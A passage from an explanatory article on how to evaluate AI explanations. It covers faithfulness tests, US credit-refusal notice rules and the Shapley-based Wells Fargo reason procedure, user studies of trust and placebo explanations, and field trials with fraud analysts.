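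Another of the eight, the prediction gap on important features, adds random noise to the top-ranked features and counts any change in the output, up or down. That would be a poor choice for a refusal letter. In the earlier loan example, the applicant's steady job counted in their favour. Removing it would change the score, but a lender should not list it as a reason for the refusal. A test that counts only changes towards approval avoids this mistake.

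### One requirement, left incomplete

All eight tests evaluate an explanation using the same kind of evidence, the model's outputs for the original and altered inputs. For this reason, Shanklin and colleagues reject the idea that the tests disagree because they rely on rival concepts of "faithfulness". One such concept might require an explanation to match the model's internal steps, and another might require it only to match how the output responds to changes.

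This argument is weaker than it looks, because their framework only allows tests that use those outputs. Zhang and colleagues took the right answer from the design of their handmade networks, and the framework excludes that kind of evidence. Rival concepts of faithfulness may therefore exist outside the eight tests.

It is also possible that the tests are noisy measures of one quantity, like several cheap thermometers in the same room. Better instruments would then agree more closely. The film-review model from earlier shows why this can't be the whole story. Its exact formula left no room for measurement error, and yet comprehensiveness and sufficiency preferred different words. The two tests define different quantities. (Some disagreement may still be noise, for example when testers agree on which inputs to compare but approximate them differently.)

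Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single, incomplete requirement. An explanation has to be accurate about the model, but only a definite claim can be accurate, and highlighting a word doesn't state one. The highlight could mean that the model's score depends on the word, or that the word is enough to support the score. A list of importance scores is just as ambiguous, because it could be meant to predict the size of each feature's effect, rank the features or only identify the top few. Jacovi and Goldberg made a similar point in 2021, when they proposed completing the requirement with the causal story that people read into an explanation.

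If this is right, a better metric won't end the disagreement. Somebody has to state what the explanation is meant to show in a particular use, and the rules and purposes of that use may help them decide.

### What US lenders must tell a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to explain refusals, and Regulation B sets out the details. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes it with an official interpretation. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. In this notice, known as an adverse action notice, the lender must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The reasons must include the principal ones, and the lender can't just say that the applicant failed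 to reach a qualifying score.

The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact.

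Under these rules, an explanation must describe the model rather than the world, which settles one dispute from the previous section. A lender that scored the age of the applicant's car must disclose it if it was a reason for the refusal, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) makes the same distinction. Its measure is how much a fact reveals about the risk of default once the rest of the credit record is known. For example, if learning an applicant's card balances and limits raises the estimated risk from 10% to 20%, the odds of default rise by a factor of 2.25. But the notice has to explain the model's score, and the balances may contribute a lot to the score even if they reveal very little beyond the payment history.

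The notices have two purposes that matter for the choice of test. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves, but that only works if the stated reasons are the real ones. The notices should also help applicants see where they fell short, so they can improve their applications or correct errors.

In 2022 the CFPB confirmed in a circular that lenders must give accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists that circular and a later one on sample forms as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The notice requirement in the underlying regulation has not changed, and the regulation still applies to algorithms.

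In April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule, summarised in its *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its discriminatory effects, even without intent to discriminate. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives July 21, 2026 as the effective date. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that two organisations challenged all three changes in a federal court in Massachusetts on October 29.

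The case for faithful reasons doesn't depend on how the lawsuit ends, because intentional discrimination remains illegal and Shanklin and colleagues consider it the main target of the notices.

### How the Wells Fargo procedure picks reasons

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe a way to choose the reasons when a complex model makes the decision. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure. The version that Shanklin and colleagues analyse has these steps:

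1. Group features that measure nearly the same thing, such as several counts of late payments, into factors.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Switch the factors from the reference values to the applicant's values one at a time, and average each factor's effect on the refusal score over every order, as SHAP does.
4. Name the factors with the largest averages in the notice.

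This variant of SHAP, called Baseline Shapley, takes the values of absent features from one reference profile instead of averaging over many. The bank only has to run the model on every mixture of the applicant's profile and the reference profile, which takes 32 runs for five features. The refusal score is normally the log-odds of default, so a higher score is worse for the applicant.

The grouping step can change the notice. Nair and colleagues tried the procedure on a neural network trained on simulated records of 50,000 credit-card customers. For one applicant, whose predicted risk of default was 86%, the largest contributions came from the number of accounts with late payments (31%) and the amount past due (29%), with the length of the credit history third (27%). A notice with room for two reasons would have mentioned late payments twice and omitted the credit history. After grouping,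 late payments accounted for 76% of the difference and credit history for 30%. (Debt had a small negative share.)

Grouping also avoids some of the impossible inputs that cause problems for removal tests. For instance, credit use is the balance divided by the limit, and Sudjianto and Burakov point out that changing only one of the three would create a record no applicant could have.

Although the procedure generates explanations, Shanklin and colleagues show that it contains an implicit test of them. Let $N$ be a notice that names $k$ of the $m$ factors, and let $x_{\setminus D}$ be the application with the factors in the set $D$ replaced by their reference values. The procedure ranks notices of the same length exactly as this correlation does:

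$$\text{Faith}(N) = \operatorname{Corr}_{D \sim \kappa}\Bigl(s(x) - s(x_{\setminus D}),\; \frac{|N \cap D|}{k}\Bigr), \qquad \kappa(D) \propto \frac{1}{\binom{m}{|D|}\,|D|\,(m-|D|)}$$

A notice does well if the refusal score tends to fall further when the replaced set contains more of the factors the notice names. The weights $\kappa$ are higher for sets that contain just one factor or all but one.

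A lender could not use this correlation to check the procedure, because the notice the procedure picks always gets the highest possible score. The formula is useful because it makes explicit two choices that someone has to defend: the reference profile and how the procedure credits factors that act together.

### Which applicants to compare with

A simple example shows how much the reference profile matters. Suppose a lender calculates a refusal score from two factors, the percentage of available credit that an applicant is using and the length of their credit history in years:

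$$s = 0.05 \times \text{credit use} - 0.3 \times \text{years of history}$$

The lender refuses anyone who scores above 1.9. One applicant uses 80% of their credit and has a two-year history, which gives a score of 4.0 − 0.6 = 3.4. The model adds the two parts, so each factor's contribution is the same whichever factor is switched first from the reference value to the applicant's. That contribution is the factor's weight times the difference between the two values.

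| Reference | Credit use | History | Score | Contribution of credit use | Contribution of history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average just-approved applicant | 60% | 4 years | 1.8 | 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 |
| Average of all applicants | 70% | 8 years | 1.1 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 |

The leading reason is credit use in the first comparison and history in the second. A removal test would confirm either ranking if the tester used the matching replacement values. With only two factors, the notice could name both, but a real model may have dozens, and then the ranking determines which ones the notice leaves out.

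Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting favours a reference close to the approval threshold. Their explanatory reason is that the notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. Their normative reason is that applicants should learn where they fell short of qualifying. Their institutional reason is that the official interpretation describes a method that compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score.

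The institutional reason is the weakest of these, because the CFPB also accepts a comparison with all applicants, as well as any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either comparison. In the example, the two comparisons give different leading reasons for the refusal. A lender can therefore comply with the regulation while choosing whichever comparison produces the more convenient notice.

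The educational argument is stronger, but it depends on which factors an applicant can change. This applicant could be approved by waiting five years or by cutting credit use to 50%. A notice that listed credit use first would be more helpful, but only because of this example's figures, as neither comparison accounts for what people can change. Nair and colleagues mention a third option that would account for this, which is to use a reference that differs from the applicant only in features that are easier to change.

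Their own illustration used a reference with a predicted default risk of 1.6%, far below the 25% cut-off for refusal. They see practical problems with using the nearest approved profile, because the lender only has an estimate of where the boundary lies, and because a reference that varies from person to person may be hard to explain to customers. An average of just-approved applicants, as in the first row of the table, avoids the second problem.

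Even near the threshold, the choice of reference can change the leading reason for refusal. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, one applicant had a recent serious delinquency (a long-overdue payment) and was using 53% of their available credit. The delinquency was the leading reason when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. With the same model and applicant, revolving credit became the leading reason when the comparison was with passing applicants who had more similar payment histories and used 27% of their credit on average.

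A lender could partly address this by calculating the reasons against several defensible reference points and listing the top reasons from each. A combined list of no more than four reasons would stay within what the official interpretation describes as helpful.

### Factors that act together

The setting gives less guidance on how to treat factors that interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use together raise the refusal score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of other factors. Baseline Shapley divides the joint effect equally, so history and credit use get 2 each, and a notice listing two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries.

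But correcting credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor named in the notice would. If the credit bureau had misreported the applicant's credit use, the notice would give them no reason to check that figure.

Two of the earlier tests give conflicting results for this notice too. The table shows how far the score falls if the applicant corrects both named factors, how much of the score remains if only those two are adverse, and the average contribution that the Wells Fargo procedure maximises.

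| Factors named | Fall if both are corrected | Score if only these are adverse | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2.75 |
| Credit use, delinquency | 7 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Credit use, history | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Comprehensiveness uses the first measure, and the notice that names credit use and delinquency scores best on it, tied with one that names history and delinquency. Sufficiency uses the second measure and gives the same result as the procedure. Comprehensiveness is the better test here for an applicant who wants to know what to fix.

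Ranking factors by how much the score falls when each is corrected alone can also miss important ones. Suppose the penalty applies if either history or credit use is adverse. Correcting only one then changes nothing, so the rule assigns zero to both, even if the penalty is the largest part of the score. Comprehensiveness handles this case better because it removes the named factors together. If the penalty were 8, the notice naming both history and credit use would rank first. The applicant would have to correct both to gain anything, but the notice could omit this.

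Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. Baseline Shapley divides a joint effect, which avoids counting it twice. That is a good reason to use it if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the score. Regulation B doesn't define the term that way, or in any way that settles how to treat interactions, so a lender that uses Baseline Shapley has to explain why shares of responsibility should determine which reasons it gives the applicant.

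The answer might also vary from state to state. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes. Applicants there could find a misreported balance even if the notice didn't mention it, so the risk that the notice hides an error would be a weaker objection to the procedure.

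### Where the approach stops

The framework applies only to feature attributions and to explanations that select a set of features. Shanklin and colleagues think a similar analysis may work for counterfactuals but haven't provided one. This gap is significant for credit because counterfactuals suit applicants who plan to reapply. The framework also doesn't cover tests that retrain the model, such as ROAR.

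The case study examines the comparisons in detail but leaves the justification of the specification's other two choices to future work. Some of that justification seems straightforward. For example, a notice doesn't have to say how much each factor contributed, so a lender has little reason to judge it by infidelity, which tests the exact size of the scores.

It also assumes that the model and its threshold make the decision alone. At many lenders, a loan officer reviews some of the applications. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and the officer then refuses the loan, the CFPB requires the lender to take the reasons from the officer's assessment. An attribution of the model's score would then explain the wrong decision, even if it was faithful to the model.

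The argument for using a reference near the threshold also lacks evidence from applicants. The prediction is that notices based on that reference will help people improve their applications. A lender could check this by sending different versions of the notice and recording who later qualifies.

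## Testing what people understand and how far they trust it

A lender could compare two versions of a notice by tracking which applicants later qualified, but this would take months or years. Most studies with people use quicker measures. Researchers ask participants how satisfied they are with an explanation or how much they trust the system, have them predict the model's output, or test whether they notice its mistakes. These measures are proxies too, and they can lead to different conclusions about which explanation is better.

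### Ratings and reliance

A trust scale is a list of statements about a system. Participants rate how strongly they agree with each one, and the researcher averages or adds up the ratings. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses ten statements about a fact-checking system, rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One is that the system is honest, and another is that its developers had good intentions. Two of the ten are negative, including one that the system is not truthful. The researcher reverses the scores for these, so a 2 counts as a 4, and someone who agrees with everything does not get the highest total.

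Long questionnaires about satisfaction or trust are tiring, so some researchers ask a single question during the experiment and save the full scale for the end. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), for example, asked participants after every scenario whether they agreed with the sentence "I trust the autonomous system".

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues that trust should match what the system can do, so a high trust score isn't necessarily good. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that every explanation format it tested raised total trust. That is an improvement only if people trusted the system too little before.

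Researchers therefore also measure reliance, which is how often people follow the AI's advice. They should measure it separately for right and wrong advice, and even then the result depends on how they define the measure. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge a language model's answers to hard exam problems, half of which were wrong. They defined false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47% for people who saw only the answer and 44% for people who also read an argument in its favour, so by this measure the argument seems to have helped slightly.

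But the people who read the argument accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers. The reported accuracy figures imply that they accepted about 58% of the wrong answers, while people who saw only the answer accepted 53%. By this measure, reading the argument did slight harm. Each group had only 25 people and judged about 100 wrong answers, so neither difference is reliable.

### Predicting the model and spotting its errors

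Forward simulation measures whether people have learned how the model behaves. A typical test has these steps:

1. Show participants several inputs with the model's outputs and explanations.
2. Show a new input and its explanation, but hide the output.
3. Ask what the model will output.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of people who saw no explanations.

In another version, the tester leaves out the explanation in step 2 to find out what participants remember. The tester can also change an input and ask how the output will change. For instance, the tester could ask an applicant who has read the letter about the refused loan to predict whether the model would approve someone with the same debts and an income of £45,000.

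When participants are asked to predict a model's output, the explanation they are shown must not reveal that output. A counterfactual that begins "you would have got the loan if" reveals that the model refused the loan, so participants could predict the output without understanding anything about the model.

A quiz on the model's errors shows participants an output and asks whether it is right, or how wrong it is. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, gave such a quiz to language models standing in for readers. The language models judged whether the error in a forecast of a household's weekly electricity use was small, medium, large or very large. They were right 42% of the time when given the attribution scores and the forecaster's overall error figures, and 39% when also given a written explanation, which is not a significant change. Always answering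 "medium" would have scored 48%, because 29 of the 60 forecasts had medium errors. Without that figure, a reader might think that either result showed some understanding.

### Placebo explanations

Suppose the bank wants to know whether explanations help its loan officers make better decisions. It could divide them into four groups. One decides without the model, one sees only the model's recommendation, one sees the recommendation with a placebo explanation, and one sees it with a real explanation. A placebo explanation, such as "The model recommends refusal because it calculated a low score", looks like an explanation but has no useful content.

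| Groups compared | What a difference between them measures |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only and no AI | The effect of the model's advice |
| Placebo and recommendation only | The effect of seeing any explanation |
| Real explanation and placebo | The effect of the explanation's content |

A study that compares a real explanation only with no explanation can't separate the last two effects.

The idea comes from Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a university copying machine and asked to go first. Some heard no reason, some heard "because I'm in a rush", and some heard the empty reason "because I have to make copies". When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% agreed when given no reason, 93% when given the empty reason and 94% when given the real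 one. When the experimenter had more pages, the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%.

The empty reason made no difference to the larger favour, yet people often cite this experiment as proof that any reason will do. The evidence for the smaller favour is thin, because each group had only about 15 people. A post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), combines the two favours and finds that the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, with a standard error of 11 percentage points. A partial replication by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), used somewhat different requests and didn't reproduce the result. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

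Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, believed they were the first to test placebo explanations, which give no real information, on an intelligent system. They showed 30 people a mock-up of a meal-planning app, which gave some of them placebos such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Only 2 of the 10 people given no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with 9 of the 10 given placebos and all 10 given real explanations.

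The participants were planning meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but 4 people in each of the other groups did. However, the placebo text included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, which may have persuaded people more than the mere presence of an explanation did.

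Poor explanations can also reduce trust. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer of them followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. A placebo group is therefore worth including because its effect is hard to predict. (Other researchers have used random or irrelevant explanations instead, including in a test with fraud analysts.)

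### The same explanations on two tasks

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the same two kinds of explanation with a forward simulation and with a real decision. They used 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI answered correctly for 75% of the meals.

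Each participant who received explanations saw both kinds, one for half of the photographs and the other for the rest. The example-based explanations showed four other plates that the AI treated as similar. The rule-based ones listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Both kinds could reveal a mistake. In one case, the examples showed that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

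For the proxy task, 183 people learned the true fat content of each meal and predicted the AI's answer. For the real task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only the AI's recommendations, and 65 saw its recommendations with explanations.

| | Examples | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: participants who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
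| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Real task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real task: participants who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People trusted and preferred the AI with examples on the proxy task, but on the real task they trusted and preferred the AI with rules. Even so, they were much better at catching the AI's errors on the real task when they saw examples. Because the question had only two possible answers, anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. Participants therefore accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations with rules and 37% with examples. Their acceptance of right recommendations differed by only 3 points, which was not significant.

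Forward simulation would not have predicted this difference, because accuracy on the proxy task was the same for both kinds of explanation. Accuracy was also low, considering that participants knew the true fat content and could have scored 75% by assuming that the AI was always right.

Buçinca and colleagues think mental effort explains the reversal. On the proxy task, people had to study the explanations, and they rated the rules as more demanding (2.94 against 2.79 out of 5). On the real task, they could skip an explanation and accept the recommendation. They may also have taken the more demanding explanations as a sign that the AI was competent.

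A further study with 11 people fits this account. They did the real task while saying their thoughts aloud, and 8 preferred the examples, as most people had on the proxy task. Speaking probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. Thinking aloud is standard in software testing, but it may change the behaviour the tester wants to observe.

The differences in trust were small, and the tasks differed in more than the attention they required. For instance, the explanations on the real task also stated the AI's recommendation. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites another experiment in which, when the AI was wrong, people did best in the conditions they trusted and preferred least.

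On the real task, people answered 46% of the questions correctly without the AI, 68% with its recommendations and 74% with both recommendations and explanations. The gain from adding explanations may have come partly from the mere presence of an explanation, since there was no placebo group. Even with explanations, people were only about as accurate as the AI alone, which answered 75% correctly.

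Which kind of explanation works better may depend on how often the AI is wrong. Overall accuracy was about the same with examples and rules, because the AI was right on most questions. If the 3-point advantage for rules is real, and people behaved the same way with a better AI, rules would lead to more correct answers overall when the AI was wrong less than about one time in six.

### Ratings that miss an empty explanation

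In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught online participants two chess tactics, the fork and the pin. Participants first practised with an AI agent that recommended a move after a mistake. One group got no explanation, one got a placebo such as "This move is the most advantageous", and one got a useful explanation such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Participants then solved new puzzles without help.

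The score for a puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds). Test scores averaged 0.129 after useful explanations, 0.110 after none and 0.102 after placebos. A perfect two-move solution scores 0.129 if it takes 30 seconds and 0.102 if it takes 48. The difference between useful explanations and placebos was significant (p = 0.024), but neither group differed significantly from the group without explanations. Shymanski and colleagues had excluded 44% of the test attempts as unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes, though at about the same rate in each group.

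Neither the satisfaction ratings nor the ratings of how much the explanations helped differed significantly between the three groups. This undermines the abstract's claim that most explanations raise satisfaction whatever their quality, since people without explanations were about as satisfied as the others. Each explanation briefly blurred the rest of the screen, which may have annoyed people and lowered their ratings. The experiment does show that a survey alone would have missed the difference between useful and empty explanations.

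With only about 30 people per group, a survey could also miss a real difference in satisfaction. In a larger follow-up, *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. A useful explanation might be that someone with a long life expectancy should claim later to get higher monthly payments, while a placebo would be only that the chosen age produced the most benefits.

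On the test, people's choices were wrong by an average of 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after placebos and 2.87 after no explanation. The difference between useful explanations and placebos was significant and, judging by the reported averages and test statistics, roughly 0.6 standard deviations. Differences between the three groups accounted for about 6% of the variation in errors.

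Satisfaction with the agent differed by only 0.04 standard deviations between the groups given placebo and useful explanations. An equivalence test narrowly confirmed that any difference was below half a point on the seven-point scale (p = 0.048). Placebos also did not make people significantly more satisfied with the practice session than no explanation did.

The wording of the questions probably matters here. Two of the three statements about the agent were about whether people had enjoyed it, and people can enjoy an agent that teaches them nothing. Other statements were about whether the explanations had helped. Ratings of these statements were 0.30 standard deviations higher for useful explanations, although the difference wasn't significant. People who made smaller errors also gave higher ratings (the correlation with error was −0.32). Ratings of helpfulness may therefore be more informative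 than ratings of enjoyment. But people who did well also tended to be more satisfied with the practice session, so they may partly have been rating their own performance.

In both experiments, the researchers wrote the explanations by hand to teach a task. The results are therefore evidence about satisfaction surveys, but they provide little evidence about how people would respond to LIME or SHAP.

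### Whether counterfactual metrics match people's ratings

When Sokol and Vogt claim that a new counterfactual algorithm needs only algorithmic tests, they rely partly on technical measures of what users want, such as making few changes. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, checked whether such measures agree with people's opinions. They generated counterfactuals for models that predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese someone is and whether a patient has heart disease. They then had 167 people rate a varied sample of 85 counterfactuals, with about 24 ratings for each.

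Participants answered five questions, including whether the explanation was understandable, plausible and satisfying. Liedeker and colleagues averaged the answers into a quality score and compared it with seven automated measures, such as the number of changed features, the size of the changes and the distance from the training data.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the "trust score" was significantly correlated with the quality score (r = 0.307), and it accounted for about 9% of the variation in quality. The trust score doesn't measure people's trust; it measures whether the changed input lies closer to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class. The other six measures had correlations below 0.1 in magnitude.

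The results also varied by topic. For mushrooms, several measures correlated negatively with the ratings (−0.38 to −0.64), including diversity, which measures how independent the changed features are of each other. For obesity, diversity and two other measures correlated positively with the ratings (0.37 to 0.52), and for heart disease no correlation was significant. Combining the measures didn't help predict the ratings. Even the best type of model had an average $R^2$ of −0.47 on new data, which is worse than always predicting the average rating.

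Liedeker and colleagues infer that people prefer small changes for mushrooms and more extensive ones for obesity. They may have this backwards, because on their rating scale 1 means "definitely yes" and 4 means "definitely no", and they do not mention reversing the scores. If they didn't reverse them, a negative correlation would mean that people liked larger changes. The correlations would be just as weak and inconsistent, but the only one that held across all three subjects would go in the wrong direction.

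The study also had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per subject, so it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. Individual raters often disagreed, which weakens any correlation with their ratings. The raters were members of the public, and doctors might judge the heart-disease explanations differently.

These results weaken the case for skipping user tests, because a good score on the usual measures is a poor predictor of how people will rate a counterfactual. But they don't refute Sokol and Vogt's claim. All 85 counterfactuals came from the same algorithm, so the study can't show whether people would rate a new algorithm's output differently.

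Even a small change in an explanation's format may affect how much users rely on an AI. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared ordinary counterfactuals with ones that give a range of values. Only people who were shown ranges relied on the AI significantly more than a group given no explanations, and this effect disappeared when participants couldn't see key features. Sokol and Vogt would probably count the ranges as a new type of explanation, and they agree that new types need user studies. But developers would then have to decide how different a counterfactual must be to count as new, and the automated measures can't determine that.

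The experiments by Buçinca and Shymanski also suggest that ratings are a poor standard for judging the automated measures. A counterfactual might help an applicant get a loan even if people dislike its format. A user test of a new algorithm should therefore include a task, such as asking applicants which of several changes would be enough for approval.

### What simple tests are good for

Sometimes the main goal of an explanation is for people to understand something. Shymanski and colleagues treat understanding as the goal in their experiments, so a test of what people have learned measures the goal directly. Understanding is also part of the goal of a refusal notice. If the bank wants applicants to know why it refused them, it can ask them to state the reasons after reading the notice.

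Acceptance can also be a legitimate goal. People may stop reading explanations they find confusing or tiresome, even accurate ones. Buçinca and colleagues think ratings of trust and preference may predict whether people will pay attention to an explanation, and recommend using these ratings alongside measures of performance.

Simple tasks can isolate an effect that a realistic task would hide. Palod and colleagues wanted participants who needed the explanation and could follow it, so they chose people who had studied science at school but probably couldn't solve the exam problems themselves.

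A simple task also suits the separate test of presentation that Sokol and Vogt recommend. The bank could show the same three scores to one group as a chart and to another as a sentence, then ask both which feature lowered the applicant's score most. The correct answer is known because the question is about what the chart or sentence shows, not whether the scores are faithful. Since both groups get the same scores, any significant difference in their answers can be attributed to the presentation.

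A poor result on such a test is more informative than a good one. People who misread a chart when told to study it will probably misread it at work too, but loan officers who read it correctly in the test may not look at it at all when they have a queue of applications.

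## Testing the whole system at work: fraud review

Researchers rarely test explanations with professionals doing their real work, but two groups ran such trials with the same three fraud analysts, the same retailer and the same model. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) found signs that explanations helped (*How can I choose an explainer*). Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) ran a more realistic trial and found no benefit (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*).

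### How the review works

The retailer's model gives each online order a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system normally approves orders that score below 500 and declines those above 617, so the analysts mostly review the uncertain cases in between. They can see the billing and shipping addresses, the items, details of the customer's device and the history of the card or account.

In the explanation conditions, the analysts also saw the six features that had contributed most to the score. Red features pointed towards fraud and green ones towards a legitimate order. Both groups tested LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for models made of decision trees) and TreeInterpreter, another explainer for such models. All three used the same format, so the explanations differed only in content.

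### The 2021 trial

In the study by Jesus and colleagues, the analysts first judged 200 orders without help from the model, then 200 with its score, and finally 300 with the score and an explanation from each explainer. Half of the orders were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

The analysts judged 62.0% of the orders correctly without the model and only 51.0% with its score. Adding explanations raised accuracy to between 56.5% and 59.7%, depending on the explainer. The analysts took an average of 60 seconds per order without the model, 45 with the score, and 43 to 50 with explanations.

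The evidence that explanations helped was therefore weak from the start. They seemed to undo part of the harm done by the score, but the analysts still did best without either. The improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant, even though Jesus and colleagues used a lenient 10% threshold. (Amarasinghe and colleagues describe it as significant, which is a mistake.)

The explainers also attributed the same score to different features. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter had 53% of their six features in common, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. LIME's explanations used just 34 of the model's 111 features in total, and one feature appeared in almost 90% of the explanations.

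### What a mistake costs

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a retailer usually loses more by shipping goods to a fraudster than by declining a legitimate order of the same value. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore used percent dollar regret, the percentage of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. With $v_i$ for the value of order $i$, and the costs they chose, the formula is

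$$\text{Regret} = \frac{3\sum_{\text{missed fraud}} v_i \;+\; 0.8\sum_{\text{false alarms}} v_i}{4\sum_{\text{legitimate orders}} v_i}$$

A legitimate order counts for four times its value because the customer is expected to bring in another three times that amount in future. A false alarm has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future business, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the order's value. A missed fraud costs three times the order's value, because the retailer loses the goods, refunds the cardholder, pays fees, and risks attracting more fraud and penalties from card processors. These numbers are estimates based on data and conversations with the analysts, but Amarasinghe and colleagues report that their findings held when they varied the estimates.

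Suppose an analyst reviews ten orders worth $100 each, two of which are fraudulent. The eight legitimate orders could bring in $3,200. If the analyst misses one fraud and gets everything else right, accuracy is 90%, but the retailer loses $300, a regret of 9.4%. If the analyst catches both frauds but declines two legitimate orders, accuracy falls to 80%, but the retailer loses only $160, a regret of 5%.

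The size of the order matters too. If the missed fraud had been worth only $20, the regret would have been 1.9%, and missing it would have been better than turning away the two customers.

### The later trial

Amarasinghe and colleagues used regret and decision time as their main measures and made several other changes. About 15% of the orders were fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work. The analysts could escalate an order to a senior colleague instead of approving or declining it. Each condition had 500 orders that the analysts had not seen before.

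There were also two placebo conditions, one showing randomly chosen features and the other showing irrelevant details such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address. In the table, every condition except the first includes the model's score.

| Condition | Regret | Average time | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
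| Model score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| Random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| Irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The score made the analysts faster and raised their accuracy by about 6 points, but it hardly changed regret because it mostly prevented false alarms, which are relatively cheap. None of the explainers significantly improved regret, accuracy or the escalation rate compared with the score alone. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed decisions, by about 16 and 14 seconds respectively.

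LIME had the highest accuracy and the worst regret, although the differences in regret between the explainers were not significant. Accuracy is a poor measure here because approving every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. If all orders had the same value, that policy would have a regret of about 13%, worse than the regret in any row of the table.

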